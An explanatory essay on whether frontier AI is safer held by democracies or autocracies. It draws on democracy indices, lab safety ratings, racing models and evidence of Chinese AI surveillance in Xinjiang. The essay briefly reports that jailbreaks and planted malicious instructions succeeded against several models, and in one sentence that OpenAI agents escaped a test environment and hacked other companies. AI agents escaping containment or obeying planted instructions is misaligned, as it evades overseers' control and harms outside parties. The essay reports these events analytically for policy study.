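# Democratic and Authoritarian Governments as Holders of Frontier AI

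## What counts as a democracy, and which governments hold frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Many AI companies and officials, most of them American, believe that democracies should build and keep these systems because an authoritarian government would use them to repress its own people and coerce others. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a typical statement of this view, argues that elected governments should be responsible for the technology and that the United States and its allies should secure a 12-to-24-month lead over China. Anthropic sells its own frontier AI, the Claude models, and competes with Chinese firms, so the policies it recommends would also help its business.

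The view assumes that a government's regime type, meaning the rules by which its rulers gain, use and lose power, predicts how safely it will use frontier AI. The prediction also has to hold for some time, since a government can change its character and keep the technology. Testing this requires knowing which governments are democracies and which have frontier AI within reach.

### The four V-Dem classes

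A leading source of data on democracy is Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. The Regimes of the World measure, which uses its data, sorts countries into four classes:

- Closed autocracy: no multiparty election decides who holds executive power.
- Electoral autocracy: multiparty elections take place, but they are not free and fair.
- Electoral democracy: multiparty elections are free and fair, with weaker limits on the executive between elections.
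- Liberal democracy: elections are free and fair, and effective courts, a legislature and civil liberties bind the executive.

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counted 35 closed autocracies, 57 electoral autocracies, 56 electoral democracies and 31 liberal democracies at the end of 2025. Only 7 percent of the world's people live in a liberal democracy.

V-Dem also gives each country a score from 0 to 1, the Liberal Democracy Index. Both the class and the score are based mostly on expert judgement. More than 4,000 scholars and other country specialists answer narrow questions, such as whether there was fraud at an election, on scales whose points are explained in writing. According to Our World in Data's guide to the method, *The “Regimes of the World” data*, each country has 38 experts on average, with about five on each topic. Some experts are stricter than others,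 so one may give a 3 where another gives a 2. To correct for this, V-Dem has experts rate descriptions of invented countries, and many also rate several real ones, so that a statistical model can estimate how harsh each rater is. The model produces a best estimate for each question and a range around it. V-Dem's researchers have looked for personal biases in the ratings and found one consistent bias, which is that experts are harder on their own country.

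Two sub-indices come out of these estimates. The Electoral Democracy Index (E below) covers the quality of elections, the right to vote, whether elected officials really hold power, and the freedoms of expression and association without which a vote means little. The liberal component (L) covers limits on the executive: the legislature, the courts, the rule of law and civil liberties. V-Dem's codebook has this formula for combining them:

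Liberal Democracy Index = 0.25 × E^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × E^1.585 × L

The Liberal Democracy Index puts half its weight on the product of a country's scores for electoral democracy and limits on the executive, so a country cannot make up for bad elections with good courts. Nord and colleagues, for example, give Singapore 0.77 for limits on the executive, slightly above the 0.75 they give the United States, but only 0.43 for electoral democracy, where the United States gets 0.74. Singapore's overall score is 0.36, and that of the United States is 0.57.

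The four classes depend on several criteria, not on ranges of scores on this index. A country is a democracy if the experts judge its elections to be multiparty, free and fair, and if its Electoral Democracy Index is above 0.5. A liberal democracy must also have transparent laws, access to justice for both men and women, and a high enough liberal component. Missing one of these is enough to put a country a class lower. For example, the United Kingdom, at 0.69 on the Liberal Democracy Index, is an electoral democracy, while Italy, at 0.64, is a liberal one. The UK's liberal component is also higher than Italy's (0.90 against 0.87), so the UK must have fallen short on transparent laws or on access to justice.

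Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call the cut-offs between classes arbitrary. V-Dem marks countries close to a cut-off with a plus or a minus sign to show that they might belong one class higher or lower. The United States was a liberal democracy until 2025 and is now an electoral democracy with a plus. The United Kingdom is also an electoral democracy with a plus, and France is a liberal democracy with a minus, so all three could belong to the same class within the margin of error.

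### Freedom House's score and labels

Freedom House, a nonprofit organisation in Washington, has rated countries since the 1970s by a different method. For its *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), which covers 2025, analysts gave 195 countries and 13 territories 0 to 4 points on each of 25 indicators. Political rights, such as fair elections and open party competition, make up 40 of the possible 100 points. Civil liberties, such as free speech, independent judges and freedom of movement, make up the other 60. Freedom House then weights the two totals equally to decide whether a country is Free, Partly Free or Not Free. It can also subtract up to 4 points for ethnic cleansing or other forced changes of population, which is why China has minus 2 for political rights in *Countries and Territories*, Freedom House's list of current scores.

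V-Dem pools separate answers in a statistical model, whereas Freedom House settles its scores through discussion. According to its *FAQ*, each analyst proposes scores and defends them at a regional meeting with staff and outside advisers, and the staff take responsibility for the final decision. The 2026 edition involved 134 analysts and 28 advisers. Freedom House is an American organisation that scores both the United States and its rivals, which invites suspicion of bias. It states in *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) that private donations, not government money, pay for the whole report.

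Freedom House's scores describe the freedom people have in practice, so armed gangs can lower a country's score as well as its government. If a state carries out air strikes or abductions in another country, Freedom House records the direct effects mainly in the other country's score. A government could therefore, in principle, use frontier AI against foreigners and keep a perfect score. V-Dem's index has much the same gap, since it covers elections and limits on the executive inside the country. Neither source measures how carefully a government handles dangerous technology, so a high score is a reason to expect care only if there is separate evidence that free elections and strong courts lead to it.

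### What it means for a government to hold frontier AI

Private firms train frontier models, and no government is publicly known to have trained one itself. A government can still hold frontier AI if it owns the systems, commands the firms that own them, or has access that others lack.

A government holds a model most fully when it owns it. A trained model consists of its weights, which are a file of learned numbers. Whoever has that file and enough chips can run, alter or copy the model without asking anyone. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research body of the government of Abu Dhabi, has built and released a family of models called Falcon since 2023. These models are state-owned, but they are well behind the frontier.

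Under legal command, a private firm keeps the weights and the state has the power to give it orders. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and Anthropic describes Chinese AI companies as under the jurisdiction and control of the Communist Party. Democracies also have powers of command. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950, to make American firms report to the government when they trained very large models. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the Act remains in force. A right to receive reports is much weaker than a right to the weights, and how strongly a government holds frontier AI depends largely on how far it could go under such laws.

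Governments can also get access to frontier AI by agreement. In mid-2025 the US Department of Defense signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A year earlier OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let a US government institute test their new models before release, and Britain's AI Security Institute does similar testing. Governments mainly gain time from this access. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and chain them into attacks by itself, to a small group of selected partners. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Communist Party would have been the first to use it, and could have used it to attack American infrastructure.

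Buying a model for military use doesn't always give a government privileged access. Anthropic also reports that the Chinese armed forces buy models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and to support cyberattacks. DeepSeek has published the weights of its best-known models, so other armies can download the same files.

The remaining route is jurisdiction over the hardware. Training a frontier model and serving it to many users take specialised chips in large data centres, and a state can refuse to let either be sold, built or switched on. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Anthropic cites an analysis forecasting that Huawei, China's main chip designer, will produce 4 percent as much computing power as the American firm Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.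 Anthropic has campaigned for tighter controls, so its choice of figures is not neutral, but few would dispute that Huawei produces less. Several governments share control over the hardware, since the supply chain runs through TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands, and the United States needs those governments' cooperation. Jurisdiction over hardware is more useful for stopping others than for using a model, because a government that seizes a data centre may still lack a working model and the people who know how to run it.

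### Holders and hosts in December 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American firms, make the strongest publicly available models. Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are some months behind. In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months" and called such estimates uncertain. If the gap stays near that size, Chinese models will match any given American capability by the following year. Chinese firms have also often published their models' weights, which gives good models to governments with little or no AI industry, although Anthropic sees these firms starting to keep their best work private.

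Other states have less capable models or host models that belong to others. In the table below, the V-Dem classes and index scores for 2025 come from Nord and colleagues, and the labels for the same year come from Freedom House.

| Country | V-Dem class | Liberal Democracy Index | Freedom House score and label | Position in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Electoral democracy (+) | 0.57 | 81, Free | Home of the leading firms; controls exports of the best chips |
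| China | Closed autocracy | 0.04 | 9, Not Free | Home of firms some months behind |
| United Kingdom | Electoral democracy (+) | 0.69 | 92, Free | Early access for testing; host of Google DeepMind, which has an American owner |
| France | Liberal democracy (−) | 0.80 | 89, Free | Home of Mistral, whose models are below the frontier |
| India | Electoral autocracy | 0.26 | 62, Partly Free | Data centres, and domestic models below the frontier |
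| United Arab Emirates | Closed autocracy | 0.08 | 18, Not Free | State-built Falcon models; site of a large data-centre project with American firms |

Only the United States and China have firms of their own at or near the frontier. The United States is therefore the only democracy that holds frontier AI for now, though its allies supply chips, machinery and some of the testing. Two countries are too few to show whether regime type predicts safe use, so the evidence has to come mostly from what democracies and autocracies have done with older technologies and other kinds of power.

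The choice of index can matter a great deal for a country in the middle, such as India. Freedom House gives India 31 of 40 points for political rights, one fewer than the United States. V-Dem gives India 0.38 for electoral democracy, about half of the American score, and classifies it as an autocracy. The results differ partly because V-Dem includes freedom of expression and association in its electoral score, while Freedom House counts them under civil liberties, where India has 31 of 60 points and the United States 49. Still, a rule to share frontier AI only with democracies could include or exclude India depending on the index used.

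A Freedom House rating of Free or Not Free is a fair guide to a country's status over the next two decades. Of the 87 countries rated Free in 2005, 76 stayed Free for the next twenty years, and 71 percent of the Not Free countries are still Not Free. But about one Free country in eight lost that rating, which is a serious risk if nobody can take frontier AI back afterwards. Partly Free ratings were much less stable. Of the 59 countries in that group, 19 had dropped to Not Free and nine had risen to Free. A country can also weaken a good deal without changing category, as the United States did when it lost 12 points over those twenty years but remained Free throughout.

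## Why might frontier AI be safer in democratic hands?

The argument for democratic control of frontier AI has four premises, though its advocates seldom set them out one by one:

1. The government that holds the most capable AI gains great influence, at home and abroad.
2. Democracies would use that influence better than autocracies would.
3. This difference lasts as long as the influence does.
4. Trying to secure a democratic lead doesn't create larger dangers than it removes.

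The argument works only if all four claims are true. Someone who accepts only the first has reason to fear any holder of frontier AI. Someone who accepts the first three can still oppose the policy if trying to get ahead makes a disaster more likely.

### Who argues for a democratic lead

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave one of the bluntest versions of this argument in *Who will control the future of AI?* (Altman, July 2024). He described two possible worlds, one in which the United States and its allies spread the benefits of AI and one in which authoritarian governments use it to expand their power. "There is no third option," he wrote. According to Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*, Altman warned that authoritarian governments with a lead in AI could force companies to hand over users' data and could build new cyberweapons. He proposed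 tighter security, rules on exports and foreign investment, international norms for AI, many more power plants, and many more data centres, which OpenAI needs for its own business.

A month earlier Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a more military case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He also had money at stake. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, reports that he launched an AI investment fund alongside the essays. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He argues that a dictator who had it could command robot soldiers and police who never disobey, so he would no longer need to fear a coup or a revolt. Aschenbrenner prefers democracy because it leaves room to change course, not because democracies have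 better values, and he admits that he doesn't know what the right values are.

Condoleezza Rice, a former US Secretary of State, said on a podcast in July 2025 that democracies are safer stewards of frontier technology, according to the Hoover Institution, which she directs. In a later interview, Stanford Engineering's *The future of emerging technologies*, she explained that she would rather mistakes happen where Congress holds hearings and reporters investigate. She concluded that the United States should "run hard and run fast" with light regulation.

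Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, draws nearly the opposite lesson about speed in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He wants democracies to gain a lead so that they can be more careful. He also ranks the actors who might use AI to seize power, placing the Chinese Communist Party first and democracies with advanced AI second, ahead of other autocracies with large data centres and of AI companies, including his own. Democracies rank so high because they have the technology and because AI tools need few people to run them, so a government could get round the safeguards that stop it from turning its army and spies on its own citizens. He would let democracies use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, and he rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home entirely.

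Anthropic's paper *2028*, published in May 2026, turned the case into a policy programme. Anthropic seeks a 12-to-24-month lead through stricter chip controls, action against Chinese firms that train their models on the outputs of American ones, and more exports of American AI. *2028* says much less than Amodei's essay about what a democratic government might do wrong.

### The influence of the leading holder

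Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence for the first premise is the Gulf War of 1991. An American-led coalition, whose weapons he estimates were 20 to 30 years ahead, destroyed the Iraqi army in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 292 people, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. He expects automated researchers to make a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years in superintelligence would give as large an advantage as the coalition had in 1991. He thinks it might even let the leader destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them. Amodei is less certain of that, but doesn't think it's safe to rely on nuclear deterrence. He worries more that the leader's advantage could keep growing, since each generation of AI can help build the next.

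The Gulf War is good evidence of what a lead of decades can do once an army has the weapons, but it is little evidence of how quickly better software becomes better weapons, which still need testing and manufacturing. Hacking needs no factories, so an advantage there could come much sooner. Anthropic thinks a government could deploy a new capability within weeks.

Anthropic also describes an ongoing contest with no finish line, in which a country with slightly worse models could still come out ahead by adopting them faster at home and selling them more widely abroad. This claim is weaker than Aschenbrenner's and easier to believe. It also makes the question of who holds frontier AI less urgent, because a country that fell behind would have time to respond.

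### War and covert action

The best evidence that democracies behave better abroad is the democratic peace, the finding that established democracies almost never fight wars against each other. Michael Doyle drew attention to it in *Kant, Liberal Legacies, and Foreign Affairs* (1983). Researchers have offered several explanations: voters bear the burdens of war, democratic leaders are used to compromise, and open debate makes their promises and threats easier to believe.

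Sceptics reply that democracies were rare until the twentieth century and that many of them had a common enemy after 1945. In *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* (2021), Kosuke Imai and James Lo found that a hidden cause, such as a common enemy, would have to be 47 times as common among pairs of democracies as among other pairs to explain away the peace between democracies. That is a very strong result for this kind of research, and it gives France or Japan a reason to fear an American lead in AI less than a Chinese one.

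But the finding is about pairs of democracies, and the two countries at or near the frontier are a democracy and an autocracy. Doyle himself stressed that liberal states have fought many wars against non-liberal ones, and thought that the principles that lead liberal states to trust each other could also make them suspicious of other states. Whether democracies are more peaceful overall remains in dispute.

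A large lead in AI might even weaken democracies' restraint. *Democracies at War* (2002), by Dan Reiter and Allan Stam, found that democracies had won more than nine in ten of the wars they started, and attributed this partly to elected leaders avoiding wars they might lose. If fear of losing is a major reason for caution, a government with overwhelming technology has less reason to be cautious. AI-enabled targeting played a prominent part in the United States' 2026 campaign against Iran, a much weaker autocracy, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI. When asked about Anthropic's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the company's system.

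Autocracies differ in how often they start conflicts. Jessica Weeks found in *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014) that leaders who answer to a civilian party elite start conflicts about as rarely as democratic leaders do, while juntas and personal dictators start more. China has a civilian ruling party, but Xi Jinping has gathered so much power that it is hard to say which group the country now belongs to.

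Covert action is another gap in the evidence. Lindsey O'Rourke counted 64 covert American attempts to change foreign governments during the Cold War, against six open ones, in *Covert Regime Change* (2018). Some of the targets were elected governments, such as Salvador Allende's in Chile. Voters can't punish a leader for an operation they never hear about, and many early uses of frontier AI against other states, such as hacking and online influence, are easy to keep secret. The democratic peace therefore supports the second premise only modestly, and mostly for relations among allies.

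### Safety practice at American and Chinese labs

Anthropic cites two main figures to support its claim that American labs are more careful. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Under a common jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's refusals), a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

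The first figure covers only what labs publish, and they may test more. In July 2025 a Chinese state-linked institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, released evaluations of 15 models from three companies. ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, notes that the institute's tests have found serious risks, but that the institute reports most results without naming the model. Outsiders therefore can't tell which companies need to improve.

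The second figure comes from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025), in which a US government testing centre compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. The centre also tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on frontier American models to obey malicious instructions planted where they would encounter them. President Trump's AI plan had ordered evaluations of Chinese models, and his commerce secretary presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". The centre therefore had a political reason to want this result, but its findings fit other evidence. SecurityWeek reported that in early 2025 Cisco, an American technology company, tried an automatic jailbreak on DeepSeek's model with 50 harmful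 prompts and succeeded every time.

Cisco's other results make it harder to blame the regime for how easily the Chinese model could be misused. The jailbreak worked 26 percent of the time on OpenAI's o1, but 96 percent of the time on Llama 3.1 405B, so Meta's American model was almost as easy to misuse as the Chinese one. The government's comparison left out Meta, Google and xAI, and included only one Chinese company.

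The Future of Life Institute's assessment covers more firms. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 2026 and a scale where an A is worth 4.0.

| Company | Home | Overall grade | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | United States | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | United Kingdom, American owner | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | United States | D+ | 1.32 |
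| Z.ai | China | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | United States | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 |

The five American-owned companies average 1.78, well above the 0.74 average of the three Chinese ones. But scores among the American-owned companies range from 0.65 to 2.66, a spread about twice as wide as the gap between the two averages. The lowest score belongs to Mistral, which is from France, a country V-Dem places one class above the United States. If democracy alone made companies careful, Mistral and xAI should have scored much higher.

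The scoring also favours companies that disclose a lot. The four that did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey (Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) have the lowest scores. The July edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025) warned that the index rewarded self-governance and information-sharing, which are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. By the December edition, reviewers were giving Chinese firms credit on some indicators for binding national rules on content labelling and incident reporting.

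Money explains some of the gap, although Meta, xAI and Alibaba are well funded and also scored badly. The Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* reports that participants at China's main AI conference in July 2026 argued that American chip controls leave Chinese labs with less computing power for safety tests. If so, the chip controls Anthropic recommends may worsen the Chinese labs' safety record, which it criticises.

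Regime type probably affects AI safety most through what each government asks of its companies. The Asia Society found that Chinese labs mostly treat safety as obeying the rules, and that those rules mainly serve to keep out politically sensitive content. A lab can follow them and still release a model that helps with weapons. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) found that none of the Chinese companies that signed international safety commitments in Seoul in 2024 had kept them, though it also described compliance elsewhere as patchy.

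Chinese practice has changed since then. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the research group Concordia AI, reported that in February 2026 the state-linked testing institute widened its safety benchmark to include frontier risks. By October the newsletter had also covered a regulator's warning about loss of control, a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and a new safety department at ByteDance. China remained a closed autocracy throughout, so practice can evidently improve without a change of regime. The figures are decent evidence that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind take more care than their Chinese competitors, but weak evidence that democracy is the reason.

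### How long the difference must last

Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, and Amodei thinks the critical period probably falls within the next several years. On that timetable, the third premise requires only that the United States stay much more democratic than China for a short time. That looks likely, even though V-Dem no longer classifies the United States as a liberal democracy.

Aschenbrenner fears that advanced AI could make a dictator impossible to remove. If so, it could do the same for an elected leader who stopped holding fair elections. The difference between democratic and authoritarian governments would then have to last for as long as the government held the technology, so advocates who share his fear can't assume that a few good years are enough.

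### The racing objection

Critics of the race to build frontier AI argue that if each side fears the other will build it first, both have a reason to skip safety work. AI that its developers can't control would be dangerous whoever held it. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that talk of a race for national survival helps create one. It draws on work by the political scientist Nathan Sears, who found that twentieth-century governments failed to remove threats to humanity because they put national security ahead of the common danger.

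Advocates reply that a large lead would give democracies time to be careful. Aschenbrenner thinks a country two months ahead would have no margin for safety, while a country two years ahead could give up part of its lead, for example by stopping for six months at a dangerous point. Amodei similarly describes chip controls as a way to give democracies a buffer they can use to develop AI more carefully. He doesn't expect the buffer to last more than a few years, because China will eventually make its own chips.

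Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this trade-off in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In the two-team case, each team chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1, which is the chance that its AI turns out safe if it wins. Every unit of safety costs a unit of progress. Enmity, also from 0 to 1, measures how much a team minds losing: at 0 it is just as happy for its rival to win safely, and at 1 it thinks that as bad as a disaster. If both teams know who is ahead, the result is:

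Leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity (to a maximum of 1)

The leader can be this careful because its rival could overtake it only by taking risks so large that it would rather lose. The advocates are right that a bigger lead allows more care, but enmity matters just as much. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. If chip controls and hostile speeches raise the lead to 0.4 and the enmity to 0.8, safety falls to 0.5. Seeking a lead makes the world safer in this model only if the lead grows by a larger proportion than the enmity. Nobody has measured either for the United States and China, and Aschenbrenner himself expects strong incentives for a first strike as one side begins to pull away.

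The lead in the formula is measured against the nearest rival, which for each leading American company is another American company. Being two years ahead of China wouldn't stop OpenAI and Anthropic from racing each other. Amodei proposes a common legal framework for companies in democracies, and Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that in July 2026 he called for mandatory safety testing and tighter chip controls. He concedes that American policymakers have largely rejected both kinds of measure. Rice's light regulation would leave the companies to restrain themselves, but the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, some citing competitors.

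Companies sometimes slow down for safety. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped a test environment and hacked into other companies, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote afterwards that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at top speed for much longer.

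Such incidents have also revived the third option that Altman ruled out in 2024. In January 2026 Amodei still thought a slowdown was untenable, because autocracies would keep going and nobody could enforce a deal. In June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On July 28 Amodei and more than a thousand other employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, 2026). Altman said the next day that he had discussed with White House officials the need to slow AI development (Axios, 2026).

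If the United States and China could check each other's compliance, an agreement might provide as much time as a lead would, with less hostility. The Future of Life Institute points out, however, that the companies' offers to pause still depend on American and Chinese developers stopping together on terms that each can verify. It adds that no company has promised to stop first, and that nobody has defined what would start or end a pause.

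## What would an authoritarian government do with frontier AI?

China is the only autocracy with AI firms near the frontier, and its police have used older kinds of AI for about a decade. Their use of those tools is the best available evidence of how an authoritarian government might use better ones.

### Police surveillance in Xinjiang

The most detailed evidence comes from Xinjiang, in north-west China, where 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live. Since late 2016 the government has restricted their movement and religion and, by credible estimates, has held up to a million of them in camps for political indoctrination. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) describes this decade of repression as crimes against humanity.

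Police in Xinjiang rely on the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a system that pools data about residents and flags people for officers to investigate. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) explains how it works. The organisation obtained a November 2017 version of the officers' phone app, and a German security company reverse engineered it. Neither had access to the central system, so they inferred some details.

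The system collects data from machines and officials. Cameras with facial recognition, checkpoints, and devices that detect nearby phones and computers help the police track people's movements. The system also takes in electricity, petrol station and parcel delivery records. Officials visit homes and add details such as a person's height, blood type, religious practice and activities abroad. The system links all of this to each person's national identity number.

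It then flags whatever the authorities consider abnormal. Much of this seems to work through simple rules, such as investigating anyone who drives a car registered to someone else. People can also set off an alert by using too much electricity or leaving their registered area without permission. The app lists 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp, and 36 types of people as needing special attention, including people who seldom use their front door.

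The system can turn an alert into a task on an officer's phone. The officer questions the person or the family, sometimes searches their phones, and records whether the case needs more investigation. The system also generates lists of people for officials to consider for detention and sends warnings to checkpoints. ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’* (2020) describes how Vera Zhou, a student at the University of Washington, scanned her identity card and face at a shopping-centre checkpoint in Xinjiang in 2019. An alarm sounded and guards pulled her aside. Outside her own police precinct, she usually said she had left her card at home and passed as a member of the Han majority, but this time she forgot.

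Leaked government bulletins, published in 2019 by ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, show how many people the system could affect. In about a week in June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang. According to The Irish Times' *China Cables*, the authorities sent 15,683 of them to camps, criminally detained 706, put 2,096 under preventative surveillance and listed another 5,508 as people they could not detain for the time being. So the police almost immediately locked up two-thirds of the people flagged. Another bulletin covered 1.87 million Uyghur users of Zapya, a file-sharing app. The authorities identified 32 of them, or about one in 58,000, as members of terrorist organisations.

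The Chinese government called the documents fabricated. It said that the camps were vocational training centres and had ended terrorist attacks in the region. Specialists ICIJ consulted judged the documents authentic, and the contents fit what Human Rights Watch found in the app.

The simple rules in the app suggest that the platform was fairly crude, at least in 2017, although one of those specialists described it as AI that replaces human judgement. The central system may have been more advanced than the app. If it wasn't, a government can intern hundreds of thousands of people without anything like frontier AI. The authorities did need a lot of labour. They sent 200,000 officials from government offices and state companies to visit and watch residents, and one official described colleagues whose eyes had turned red from the work. Modern AI could take over much of this work, such as reading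 messages, comparing people's answers and writing reports.

### Newer uses of AI

*Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the Washington nonprofit C4ADS, found that police in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong were still buying AI tools that identify people by their faces or bodies. The study drew on more than 300,000 government and company purchasing records, according to *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026). The "Five Poisons" are the groups that the Communist Party considers most threatening, including Uyghurs, Tibetans and democracy activists. Kondi found similar surveillance in Inner Mongolia, although Mongols are not one of these groups.

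The party has also begun to use language models to automate censorship, improve surveillance and suppress dissent before it spreads, according to *The Party's AI* (2025) by ASPI, an Australian research institute. Yeung's CNN report on the same research, *China’s censorship and surveillance were already intense. AI is turbocharging those systems*, describes other AI tools to predict public demonstrations and monitor prisoners' moods. Governments often buy systems that work less well than the seller promised, so the tools for predicting demonstrations may not work.

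Better AI could let authoritarian governments enforce rules that they can't enforce now. A Chinese law that took effect in mid-2026 forbids parents to teach their children ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026) argues that only AI could realistically supply enough labour to enforce such a broad law. This is a forecast, but the 200,000 officials in Xinjiang give some idea of how much labour enforcement would take.

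An authoritarian government can use frontier AI without holding it. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a suspected intelligence operation aligned with the Chinese government had misused its Claude models from December 2025, according to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026). Anthropic said it had disrupted the operation, which it could do because the models run on computers it controls.

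### Does facial recognition reduce protest?

It is hard to measure whether surveillance prevents protest, because police buy most of it where they expect unrest. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) partly overcame this problem in *AI-tocracy*. The four economists searched nearly three million Chinese government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019 for the names of 7,837 facial-recognition firms, and found 28,023 contracts with the police and other security agencies. They compared these with 9,267 episodes of unrest that news media reported between 2014 and 2020, including protests, public demands, and threats such as a call for a boycott.

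Local police in China bought more facial recognition technology in the three months after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure typically varies), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to check that the unrest was the cause. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether people in a particular city also protest, but it gives the police no separate reason to buy cameras. Unrest that the weather helped to explain had a larger effect on purchases, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

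The same method let the researchers test whether the technology reduced unrest. Weather that favours protest should lead to more unrest everywhere, unless something holds people back. The effect of such weather was about a quarter smaller where the police had bought one standard deviation more facial recognition, and about half as large where they had also bought more cameras. Cameras alone didn't reduce unrest, and neither did AI bought by public hospitals, schools and banks.

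This is decent evidence that facial recognition helps a government prevent some protests, though far from all. The estimate of a quarter is not very precise, and two of its four versions are not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The police also chose where to buy, so places with a lot of AI may differ from others in ways the economists couldn't measure.

Repression helped the AI industry too. Two years after its first security contract in an area with recent unrest, a firm had released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 percent. Some of the extra products were for ordinary businesses, and the firm was three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues conclude that autocracy and AI innovation can strengthen each other. They don't think China's stability rests mainly on AI, or that its AI industry grew mainly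 out of repression. Still, advocates of a democratic lead shouldn't assume that autocracy will stifle Chinese innovation.

### Could AI make autocratic rule permanent?

Police departments that bought facial recognition hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits did desk work. Anthropic fears a much more extreme version of this change. It argues that autocrats have always been limited by their need for human enforcers, and that powerful AI may remove that need.

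Human enforcers sometimes refuse to suppress protests. In October 1989, East German security forces held back when about 70,000 people protested in Leipzig, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. But a single refusal often doesn't stop a crackdown. Earlier that year, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian had refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The party replaced him, and other units carried out the order. Robot soldiers of the kind Aschenbrenner describes would never refuse, so starting a protest would be riskier.

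Regime insiders overthrow autocrats more often than popular uprisings do. In *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (2009), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 autocratic leaders who had lost power by unconstitutional means since the Second World War. Coups removed 205 of them, or 68 percent, while popular uprisings removed 32. AI could protect a ruler from coups by monitoring his generals and by making him less dependent on them.

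However, most coups don't bring democracy. Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz found in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014) that fewer than half of leadership changes in autocracies ended the regime. When a regime did end, another autocracy replaced it about half the time. AI that prevented coups would therefore often just keep one autocrat in power instead of another. It would do more serious harm by preventing the occasional leadership crisis that opens the way to democracy.

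Death has always limited how long an autocrat can rule. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could preserve a ruler's aims after he dies. A government could store a detailed description of its goals in AI systems, keep many copies to correct errors, and have the systems enforce those goals for millions of years. This would be an extreme case of lock-in, in which ordinary political change can no longer remove a regime or set of values.

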